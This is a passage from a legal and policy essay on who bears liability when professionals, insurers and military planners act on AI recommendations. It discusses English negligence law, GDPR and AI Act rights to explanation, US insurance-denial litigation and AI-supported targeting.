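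Courts also allow valuers a margin for honest disagreement. In *K/S Lincoln v CB Richard Ellis Hotels* (2010), the judge put it at about 5% either side of the true value for a standard home, and more for unusual properties. For a flat worth £250,000, the range is £237,500 to £262,500. If the AI tool had returned £260,000, the surveyor would not be liable, even without checking it. The figure of £300,000 is well outside the range, but the buyer must still show that the surveyor took too little care.

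### What the UKJT expects of professionals who use AI

The UKJT's non-binding Legal Statement, published on 7 July 2026 after a public consultation, is the fullest account of how this standard applies to AI. The taskforce's chair is Sir Geoffrey Vos, who as Master of the Rolls is head of civil justice in England and Wales (Henderson Chambers, *Lucy McCormick Co-Authors UKJT Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The law firm Mills & Reeve notes that the drafters warn against applying the statement to individual cases. Another firm, Mishcon de Reya, still expects judges to find it persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026).

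A machine-learning valuation tool fits the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's definition of AI as autonomous technology, but a spreadsheet that applies a formula the surveyor can read probably does not. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) reports the drafters' view that a court will need expert evidence of what a reasonable professional would have done, and that the answer is "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific". Professional bodies' rules will also count, including, for surveyors, a Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) standard that requires a written decision on whether an AI output is reliable.

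Some of the checking comes before the tool produces anything. Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* quotes the drafters' example of a professional who uses a system for client work without "proper due diligence", particularly if the system is new or comes from an untested provider. The professional should also make sure that someone has tested the system enough to show that it suits the task. A tool that performs well on modern flats in Manchester may do badly on converted farmhouses in Wales, so a surveyor who knows only its national error rate does not know whether it suits the job.

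Professionals must also understand the tool well enough to explain to a client in broad terms how it works, though they do not need to follow the mathematics. A surveyor, for example, should know what data the tool uses, how recent the sales are, and whether it can account for damp or a short lease. Clyde & Co point out that ignorance of the tool would itself support an argument that the professional could not have used reasonable care.

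A&O Shearman report that an adviser may breach its duty by failing to tell a client where AI was used, and probably does so by putting confidential information into an insecure system. Telling the client does not replace the other checks, however, and the buyer, who is not the client, may never learn that AI was used.

Finally, the drafters think that a professional who fails to oversee the outputs is likely to be negligent. Oversight may include identifying and dealing with the risk of errors and bias. It could mean anything from reading the output to redoing the work, and the most useful test is whether the check could change the recommendation. A surveyor who looks at a valuation of £300,000 and finds it plausible has checked very little, while one who finds that the flat downstairs sold for £245,000 last month has a reason to change the figure.

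An adviser who takes reasonable care will still miss some errors. Clyde & Co describe a clinician who was right to use a tool but acted on a wrong output. The clinician will argue that relying on the tool was reasonable. If the court agrees, the negligence claim fails, and the patient may have to claim against the company that built or supplied the tool. Similarly, better testing and checking by an adviser make third parties less likely to suffer a loss, but also make it harder for them to recover from the adviser if they do.

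### Can an adviser be negligent for not using AI?

The UKJT also thinks that reasonable care may sometimes require an adviser to use AI. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* lists the UKJT's three examples: a radiologist who does not use an affordable system that is extremely effective at finding tumours; an auditor who does not use AI to look for fraud among similar transactions too numerous for people to review individually; and a solicitor who fails to advise a client to consider an AI-assisted tool for reviewing a large volume of documents.

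A&O Shearman object that if several tools can do a job properly, the choice between them should be the professional's. They read the radiologist example as suggesting that liability will arise only where the choice makes a major difference to the outcome, but accept that some of the drafters' other examples involve smaller differences.

*Bolam* answers much of this objection. A surveyor who values flats by hand is not negligent as long as a responsible body of surveyors still does so and can give good reasons for it. The auditor's position is weaker because the alternative to AI is to leave most transactions unexamined. The solicitor in the third example only has to raise the option. *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) notes that a client may prefer to give up a possible benefit of AI to avoid a risk. The professional's job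 is then to explain the options competently.

Clyde & Co see some tension between a duty to use AI and a duty to oversee it, particularly when the system is more accurate than the clinician. If a tool misses 5% of tumours and a radiologist working alone misses 15%, a radiologist who overrules the tool on instinct may make the results worse. Oversight is more useful when the radiologist knows something the tool did not, for example that the scan belongs to another patient or that a shadow is a surgical scar.

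### The lawyer's duty to check sources

For legal research, the courts have set a clearer minimum. *R (Ayinde) v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) dealt with two cases together. In one, a barrister cited five non-existent judgments in a homeless man's claim against a council. In the other, 18 of the 45 citations in the papers were to cases that did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research that the client had done with AI tools.

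The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before using them. 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* lists the sources the court had in mind, including the government's legislation database, the National Archives' collection of judgments and the databases of reputable legal publishers. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on AI research done by someone else, such as a trainee or colleague. The Bar Council adds that the court told the profession's leaders and regulators to take practical measures to ensure that lawyers comply.

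Chambers and Partners report that lawyers bringing a claim in one tribunal must now confirm on a form that each authority exists, that a reader can find it from the citation, and that it supports the point. Lawyers can check the first two in about a minute by searching a database. The third takes longer because they have to read the judgment, but it catches a less obvious error, in which the AI system cites a real case for something the court never decided.

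*Ayinde* concerned lawyers' duties to the court rather than negligence, but a judge deciding what a competent solicitor would have done is unlikely to accept less checking. The principle also works outside law, because it requires a source that does not depend on the tool. A surveyor can look up sale prices at the Land Registry, and a doctor can go back to the patient's notes. Asking the same chatbot whether its answer is correct does not count. Surveyors have a harder task than lawyers, because comparable sales only show that a valuation is in a sensible range, while a database can prove that a judgment exists.

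### What the adviser can see

Some recommendations can't be conclusively checked against an outside source, so the adviser depends more on what the tool reveals. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a legal duty to "cross-examine" AI advice, based on American law about professionals who rely on specialists. For example, a lawyer who uses a forensic accountant's analysis must exercise independent judgement, notice obvious mistakes, and ask questions when the analysis is unclear or goes beyond the accountant's expertise.

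Yao limits this duty according to what the system shows its user. An AI system used for consequential advice should show its sources, how uncertain it is, and where its training data were thin. The developer should bear more of the liability if the system presents a guess as an established fact, and the professional should bear most of it if they ignore a warning that the answer is unverified. Yao applies this to *Mata v Avianca* (2023), in which New York lawyers filed and then defended judgments that ChatGPT had invented. Yao argues that the developer might be liable if the interface had presented the citations as retrieved authorities and given no warning.

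The proposal is right that nobody can question reasoning they cannot see, but it gives too much weight to what the tool displays. The lawyers in *Mata* could have looked up the cases however confident the chatbot seemed. A professional's duty should depend on every check that was reasonably available, including those outside the tool. Developers could also easily meet a disclosure rule by printing the same warning on every answer, which would not help users identify the wrong ones. The lawyers in *Cork v Smith* received warnings and carried on. A confidence score is more useful, provided that it is accurate. If a tool marks 100 valuations as 90% certain to be within 5% of the true price, about 90 of them should fall within that range.

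American medical regulation contains a similar idea. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) regulation of medical devices. The FDA's current guidance on the exclusion is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To qualify, software must meet four conditions. The fourth, reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), is that the software must be intended to let a health professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

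The FDA considers how the doctor will work as well as what the software displays. The National Law Review reports that the agency will consider how urgent the decision is and how far the software automates it. A doctor with 30 seconds to act cannot review ten pages of reasoning. Another article in the National Law Review adds that the software should give the doctor relevant information about the patient, including what is unknown. The law firm Hooper, Lundy & Bookman describes a new concession for software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate. Tools that analyse medical images do not qualify for the exclusion from device regulation, so software that looks for tumours on scans is still regulated.

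The FDA uses its test to decide how to regulate software, and passing it does not show that any doctor reviewed the software's recommendations. A hospital could buy a fully transparent tool and give its doctors no time to read the explanations. The test is still useful for judging an adviser's choice of tool. If a tool gives a surveyor only a valuation, with no comparable sales or range, the surveyor has to find other evidence before signing.

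### How mock jurors judge doctors who reject AI advice

A duty to check an AI system's recommendations has little effect if advisers expect courts to punish them for rejecting its advice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how American adults judge doctors who accept or reject such advice, with 1,356 participants remaining after exclusions. Each participant read one version of a story in which an AI system recommended either the standard chemotherapy dose of 900 mg or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg for a patient with ovarian cancer, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

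In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Americans, Germans and German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the doctor gave. Higher ratings mean that participants judged the decision more reasonable.

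| Study and participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobia and colleagues, US public, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| Tacconelli and colleagues, US public, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| Tacconelli and colleagues, German public, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| Tacconelli and colleagues, German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

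In the first study, following the AI system's advice added 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave, and giving the standard dose added 0.68. Participants thought it more reasonable to give five times the standard dose on the AI system's advice than to give the standard dose against it. The American replication found the same pattern, but following the advice added only 0.42 points. The two studies recruited people through different companies, so the drop does not prove that attitudes changed.

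When the AI system recommends the standard dose, every group judges rejecting it to be worse than accepting it. When the system recommends the unusual dose, the 2026 study found no meaningful difference between accepting and rejecting it, so a doctor who ignores that advice and sticks to the standard dose gains little protection.

Hindsight may explain part of this. The chosen treatment always failed, so participants who read that a doctor had rejected the AI system's advice could infer that the advice had been right. They also heard no expert witnesses and did not discuss the case with anyone. In England, judges decide medical negligence claims without a jury, so the German doctors may be a better guide than the American public. The German doctors' ratings were generally more forgiving of the fictional doctor but still favoured accepting the AI system's advice.

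Radiology experiments show a similar penalty for disagreement. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 people read about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. According to AZmed, a company that sells radiology AI, 72.9% held the radiologist liable for missing a brain bleed that the AI system had flagged, compared with 50.0% when the system had missed it too. For lung cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%. Telling participants that half of the system's flags were false reduced the brain-bleed figure from 72.9% to 48.8%. Evidence of a tool's error rate can therefore protect a professional who had good reason to disagree with it.

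In a follow-up study, the radiologist again missed an abnormality that the AI system had found. *Medical malpractice and AI*, in Radiology Business, reports that when the radiologist had read the scan once, nearly three-quarters of mock jurors thought the radiologist had failed in their duty, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. The mistake and the harm were the same in both cases, so the jurors were giving credit for the second reading. That fits a standard based on care, but it could also reward a second look that had little chance of changing the diagnosis. AJMC (2026), an American healthcare journal, notes that the study did not test whether reading twice helps when the AI system misses the abnormality.

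### When following the machine is the safer choice

*Explainability matters* (Wei, Verona and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple model to show how liability can discourage checking. A doctor receives a diagnosis from an AI system that gives no reasons. The doctor is not liable for following correct advice or rejecting wrong advice. A doctor who rejects correct advice bears the whole loss, but one who follows wrong advice may share the loss with the manufacturer, because the system misled the doctor.

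Let *L* be the loss, *p* the chance that the AI system is right, and *s* the share of the loss that the doctor bears when both are wrong. The doctor's expected cost is (1 − *p*)*sL* for following the advice and *pL* for rejecting it, so following it costs less whenever *p* is greater than *s*/(1 + *s*). If the doctor would bear half the loss, the threshold is one-third.

Suppose the loss is £100,000, and the doctor would be liable for all of it after wrongly rejecting the system's advice but for only £50,000 after wrongly following it. If the doctor's own examination suggests that the advice has only a 40% chance of being right, following it has an expected cost of £30,000 (60% of £50,000), and rejecting it has an expected cost of £40,000 (40% of £100,000). A doctor worried only about liability would therefore follow advice that is probably wrong.

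The problem disappears if *s* is 1, because the threshold rises to one-half and the doctor has no reason to follow advice that is more likely to be wrong than right. The UKJT's view that a professional is likely to be negligent for failing to oversee AI outputs pushes *s* towards 1 in English law. The mock-juror studies suggest that a doctor who agreed with the system may still find the decision easier to defend. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the radiology follow-up, told Radiology Business that if you disagree with AI as a radiologist and are wrong, it will be "used against you".

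Wei and colleagues argue that explanations would help, because a doctor who is given the system's reasons can assess them and has less excuse for repeating a mistake. Their second model compares always agreeing with the system to assessing each answer independently. With a system that is right 70% of the time and only half explainable on the paper's scale, assessment reduces liability only for doctors who are at least 81% as diligent as a perfect doctor. With full explanations, the threshold falls to 50%. These percentages come from assumed formulas, not from observing doctors, and the model leaves out the time that checking takes. It also assumes that the explanation is accurate, but a convincing false explanation could make a doctor less likely to notice a mistake.

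### Does care for an outsider require extra checks?

One competent check usually protects both the lender and the buyer, but the lender may have much less to lose. Suppose the surveyor values the flat at £300,000 when it is worth £250,000, and the lender advances only £150,000. The flat still covers the loan, so the lender loses nothing, but a buyer who pays £300,000 overpays by £50,000. If only the lender's loss counted, the surveyor could justify very little checking. Once the surveyor also owes the buyer a duty, the buyer's loss must count too when deciding how much care is reasonable.

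Protecting a third party may also require checking how often a tool makes each type of error. Suppose an insurer tests two AI tools on 200 old claims, of which 100 were valid. The first tool wrongly rejects ten valid claims and wrongly accepts ten invalid ones. The second wrongly rejects 18 and wrongly accepts two. Both are 90% accurate, and the insurer may well prefer the second because it would pay out less. But a patient with a valid claim has an 18% chance of wrongful rejection with the second tool, compared with 10% with the first. A doctor who asks only about overall accuracy will not notice this difference.

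An adviser can also find out whose interests the tool was set up to serve. An insurer might instruct a language model to look for grounds to refuse a claim. That may be a legitimate way to prepare the insurer's case, but it is unsuitable for a report that a doctor will sign as an impartial medical opinion. The UKJT's requirement that a system suit its task supports this distinction, since writing an impartial report is a different task from arguing for the insurer. The doctor should ask to see the instructions, or have the tool search as thoroughly for evidence in the patient's favour.

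Whatever the underlying model's defaults, a doctor still needs to ask what instructions an insurance tool has been given. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic tells Claude to be honest and considerate towards people it is not acting for, but not to represent their interests. OpenAI's Model Spec likewise gives authority to developers and users rather than third parties, within limits meant to prevent serious harm to others. A company that builds an insurance tool on one of these models can add instructions that favour the insurer, and the doctor may not see them.

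Negligence law requires these extra checks only if the adviser owes the outsider a duty. The flat's buyer has a good argument for a duty, but *Kapfunde* is a serious obstacle for the insurer's patient. Professional rules may require some checks even where negligence law does not. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, requires them to take reasonable steps to check that the information in their reports is correct, and forbids them to leave out relevant information deliberately. A doctor who signs a one-sided AI summary without opening the patient's records could face disciplinary proceedings even if the patient cannot sue.

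A duty to a third party also does not enlarge the job the adviser was hired to do. The buyer in *Smith* could expect a careful mortgage valuation, but not a full structural survey that nobody had ordered. Similarly, the buyer of the flat can expect the surveyor to test the AI figure against local sales and follow up anything suspicious, but not to audit the software company's training data.

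## What can people demand when the recommendation is about them?

The subject of a recommendation, such as a refused loan applicant or an insured patient, may have no claim in negligence. EU data-protection law gives these people some rights to an explanation and to have a human reconsider the decision, and they do not have to prove that anyone was careless.

### When a score counts as a decision

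Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. If the decision uses health data, the organisation needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

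Article 22 looks easy to avoid. A bank can have an employee approve each refusal, and a company that only supplies scores can say that its customers make the decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made the second argument to a woman known in the proceedings as OQ. A lender had refused her a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency gave OQ her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret.

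The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*. The referring German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. The CJEU held that if the recipient "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Article 22 therefore applied to the agency as well as to banks.

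The court worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally could not, because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score. An outsider faces the same problem when an adviser buys an AI tool and sees only its output.

The CJEU also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. SCHUFA could therefore produce such scores only under one of the exceptions, and the German court had to decide whether German law provided one.

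### Why the quality of the human check matters in law

Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law site, pointed out that the result in *SCHUFA* depends on a finding of fact about how banks behave. The same score could be an automated decision when one bank uses it and ordinary information when another does.

Suppose two banks each receive 1,000 applications from people with low scores. The first refuses 980 of them. The second reads the applicants' bank statements and refuses 700. The score probably decides the outcome at the first bank but not at the second. The court set no percentage, however, and a high refusal rate doesn't prove that the score decides, because careful loan officers would also agree with an accurate score most of the time. To tell the difference, a court would need to know what the officers read, how long they had, and whether they could overrule the score.

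Europe's data-protection regulators ask for much the same evidence in guidelines they adopted in 2018. Under these guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a token human reviewer. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In negligence, poor scrutiny helps to show that an adviser fell below the standard of care, while under Article 22 it can make the decision unlawful even if the score was right.

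*SCHUFA* involved two separate organisations, but its reasoning should also apply to an insurer that runs its own tool and employs its own doctors. If its doctors sign every refusal the tool proposes and never open the patients' files, the insurer will struggle to argue that a human made the decisions. Since the tool uses health data, the insurer would then need the patients' explicit consent or a suitable law.

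Whether a supplier's score counts as a decision depends partly on how its customers use it. A software company that processes data only on an insurer's instructions can argue that the insurer is responsible, whereas SCHUFA decided for itself how to use people's data. In *Mobley v Workday*, American job applicants are trying to hold a supplier liable under discrimination law instead.

*SCHUFA* does not bind British courts, which no longer have to follow new CJEU judgments. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has replaced the British version of Article 22. It allows more automated decisions, provided that people can object and have a human reconsider the decision, but keeps tighter limits where the decision uses health data. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", so the statutory test now includes the quality of human scrutiny.

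The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. In spring 2026, a draft compromise between member states dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The proposal is separate from the amendments to the EU's AI Act that became law in July 2026.

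### What counts as an explanation?

A person subject to a solely automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15 of the GDPR. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) explains what that means. A mobile phone company refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet sent her information suggesting that her credit was very good. It said it had given certain data about her "equal weighting" and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest.

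An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling thought the company had already complied. CK went back to court. An expert advised that the company should disclose the data it had used, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

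The CJEU recognised a right to an explanation. The company must describe, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is sufficient. The court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result.

Suppose the phone company requires a score of 60 and CK scored 54. If the agency tells her that an unpaid bill on her record lowered her score by ten points, she knows that correcting a mistake about that bill would bring her to 64 and get her the contract. If the bill is genuine, she knows there is no point in disputing it. But she could not tell from this explanation whether ten points is a fair penalty, or whether the system treats people from her district worse than others.

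The words "actually applied" matter because a language model's explanation of a refusal may be unrelated to the real reason. Rerunning the system with one fact changed gives better evidence of that reason, although this takes several runs if the system gives varying answers to identical inputs.

A company that wants to withhold trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that Austria could not have a general rule denying access to trade secrets. This helps outsiders because the company no longer decides alone what stays secret. But few people would litigate for as long as CK, who wanted a €10 phone contract and had been trying to enforce a ruling from 2019.

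Oddly, the patient loses the right to an explanation of the system's logic if the insurer's doctor really reviews the file, because the decision is then no longer solely automated. The patient can still ask for a copy of their personal data, but that may not show how the AI recommendation influenced the doctor.

### The AI Act's rights and their postponement

The EU's AI Act fills part of this gap, because its right to an explanation does not require the decision to be solely automated. The Act covers "high-risk" systems, including those used for purposes listed in its Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. It calls an organisation that uses a system the deployer. Deployers have internal duties, such as keeping logs, and three duties that matter directly to the people affected.

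The first right is notice. Under Article 26, quoted in full by activeMind.legal, deployers must tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*. People who don't know that software was involved are unlikely to ask about it, so the other rights depend heavily on notice.

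Some deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using a high-risk AI system. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, this duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems. These deployers must report the results to a regulator, but Article 27 doesn't give the people affected a right to read them.

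Article 86 of the AI Act lets people demand an explanation of a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them and that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so CK would still use the GDPR. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must let people challenge the decision effectively. An employer that says only "software ranked the candidates and a manager made the final choice" would not meet that standard.

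All three duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus took effect and postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the reasons were late technical standards and delays in setting up national regulators. The table lists the resulting dates for Annex III systems.

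| Duty | Who owes it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Notice (Article 26) | Deployers whose systems make or help to make decisions about people | 2 December 2027 |
| Impact assessment (Article 27) | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance | 2 December 2027 |
| Explanation (Article 86) | The deployer that took the decision | 2 August 2026, but possibly with little effect until December 2027 |

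For high-risk systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices, the postponed rules apply from 2 August 2028.

People have formally had the right to an explanation under Article 86 since August, because the Omnibus did not postpone that article. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general application date stayed the same. But the Omnibus did postpone the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, so a deployer can argue that there are no high-risk systems to explain yet. A claimant can reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III and that lawmakers chose not to delay the article.

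The deployer has a second argument, which seems stronger. The Act exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed rules apply, unless the system's design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, the exemption covers every system in use today. An employer could buy another copy of an old screening tool in 2029 and remain exempt, provided the design had not changed. For systems intended for use by public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030, the deadline for them to comply.

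Even after 2027, the Act may not help the insurer's patient. The insurance entry in Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, which does not obviously include a tool that recommends whether to pay a claim. The patient may have to rely on the GDPR and prove that the doctor's review was only a formality.

### The insurer's doctor in the United States

American health insurers employ doctors to decide whether treatment was medically necessary. These doctors advise the insurer rather than the patient, but the patient or their employer usually has a contract with the insurer. That contract often matters more in court than any duty the doctor might owe the patient.

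In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest insurers, had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of the previous year, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared the patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it, and doctors signed denials for the mismatches in batches. Reviewing 300,000 claims takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each.

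Cigna called the reporting inaccurate. It said that the software did simple sorting and was not AI, that the process was meant to speed up payment for routine, relatively cheap procedures, and that nobody missed treatment, because the patients had already had it. But the patients could still be left with the bill. The complaint about scrutiny also holds however simple the software was, because no doctor can open and read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. A doctor signing that quickly could not have noticed that a patient had a good reason for an unusual test.

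California responded to this kind of practice with SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025. Under the act, an AI tool may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may do that, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The tool also may not base its output only on data about groups of patients, and regulators can inspect it.

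The law is better than only requiring a doctor's signature because it specifies what the doctor must consider. However, it sets no minimum time for a review, and a patient cannot easily find out whether the doctor read the file. Federal law also prevents California from applying it to health plans that large employers fund themselves, or to Medicare Advantage, under which private insurers cover older and disabled people at the government's expense. Federal rules do require those insurers to base decisions on each patient's circumstances and to have a suitable health professional review any denial made on medical grounds.

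The best-known court case concerns Medicare Advantage. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. According to the original complaint, Gene Lokken, who was 91 and had broken his leg and ankle, lost cover after 19 days of physical therapy. His family then paid about $150,000 for his care. His family and that of another patient who died sued in November 2023. They allege that the tool overrode doctors' judgement and led the insurer to stop paying too early. UnitedHealth says the tool is a guide for planning care and does not make coverage decisions.

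The complaint alleges that patients win more than 90% of appeals against these denials, but that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If so, of every 10,000 patients refused cover, 20 would appeal and at least 18 would win. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the success rate of appeals doesn't show how many of all denials are wrong. But even if only 10% of the other 9,980 denials were wrong, 998 wrong denials would stand while appeals corrected 18, and a right of appeal does little for outsiders who are too ill to use it.

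In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim held that federal Medicare law displaced several of the families' claims, but he let those based on the insurance contract continue (Midpage, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, 2025). The plan documents said that clinicians would make coverage decisions, and the families argue that UnitedHealth broke that promise by using the tool (Chipman and Graham, *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, 2026). Because these claims rest on the contract, the families do not need to prove that a reviewing doctor owed them a duty of care. Patients whose insurer had made no such promise would have a harder case.

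The families had to seek information through the courts, and waited more than two years for an order to release it. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge told UnitedHealth to hand over documents, granting requests wholly or partly in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. UnitedHealth must include any records that show whether the tool was designed to override doctors' clinical judgement, Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* reports. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, sees the order as a sign that such cases are making progress. The documents may still show that clinicians made the decisions.

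The case is far from a trial. In May 2026 the court set a new deadline of September for the families' expert evidence on whether they may sue on behalf of all affected patients (US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026)). By August the two sides were arguing over a new defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from awarding damages that would alter a price a regulator has approved. The families object that UnitedHealth raised this defence more than a year after the deadline (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (2026)). As of August, no court had decided whether UnitedHealth let the tool replace its clinicians.

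### Civilians and AI-supported targeting

Civilians near a military target have fewer rights than any of these people. Intelligence staff, planners and military lawyers advise a commander on what to attack, and some of their recommendations now come from AI systems. The people who may be killed cannot see the recommendation or contest it in time. The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

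In armed conflict, the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. If there is doubt about whether a school is being used for military action, they must presume that it is not. They must also call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Because the duty to verify covers planning, a staff officer who prepares a target cannot leave all the checking to the commander.

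The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Since 2023 the Pentagon has told planners, in its law-of-war manual, to presume that people and objects are civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise.

What is feasible depends on the time and information available. An officer who approves an AI system's recommendation without looking at a recent satellite image that is available has not done everything feasible. If the officer makes every practicable check and is still wrong, the rule has not been broken. In this respect the duty resembles reasonable care, although a violation does not by itself give the victim a right to damages.

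The strike on a school in Minab, which killed about 120 children during the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, shows how little outsiders may learn afterwards. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled system from the American company Palantir, helped US forces to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. A pace of one target every 86 seconds does not by itself prove that people failed to check them. Reviewing 1,000 targets for half an hour each would take 500 hours, which 63 people could do in one eight-hour shift, and staff may have reviewed many of the targets before the war.

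The cause is disputed. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude played in the strike. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

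If the intelligence was out of date, the main legal issue is whether the planners could feasibly have obtained up-to-date information about the building. They may have been able to even if the AI system worked exactly as designed. Amodei's point about the final decision does not resolve this issue either, because a human who approves a target may have checked it thoroughly or hardly at all.

Criminal law is unlikely to cover an adviser who was only careless. The main war crimes for attacking civilians require intent or knowledge, though armed forces can discipline people for negligence. After an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the US military disciplined 16 of its personnel but charged none of them with a crime. It paid $6,000 for each person killed. The military makes such payments voluntarily and without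 admitting liability.

Civilians harmed in war can rarely sue. A state that violates the law of armed conflict may owe compensation, but the claim normally belongs to the victims' state. American statutes exclude claims arising from combat. In *Koohi v United States* (1992), families sued over an Iranian airliner that the warship USS Vincennes had shot down in 1988, killing 290 people. The crew had mistaken the airliner for a fighter. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. A federal appeals court rejected the families' claims against both the government and the companies that had built Aegis.

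Iran also took the United States to the International Court of Justice. The two countries settled in 1996. Without accepting legal liability, the United States agreed to pay $300,000 for each Iranian victim who had been earning a wage and $150,000 for each of the others. Iran had brought the case partly under a 1955 treaty with the United States. The United States has since withdrawn from that treaty, so Iran could not use it to bring a claim for the children of Minab.

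## Do advisers catch the errors in AI recommendations?

A doctor's review of an AI recommendation protects the patient only if the doctor can tell when the recommendation is wrong. In experiments, professionals notice some errors and miss many others, even after training. They also reject much correct advice. Most of the experiments tested doctors, so the results are a less reliable guide to how surveyors, auditors or financial advisers behave.

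### Wrong advice and missing advice

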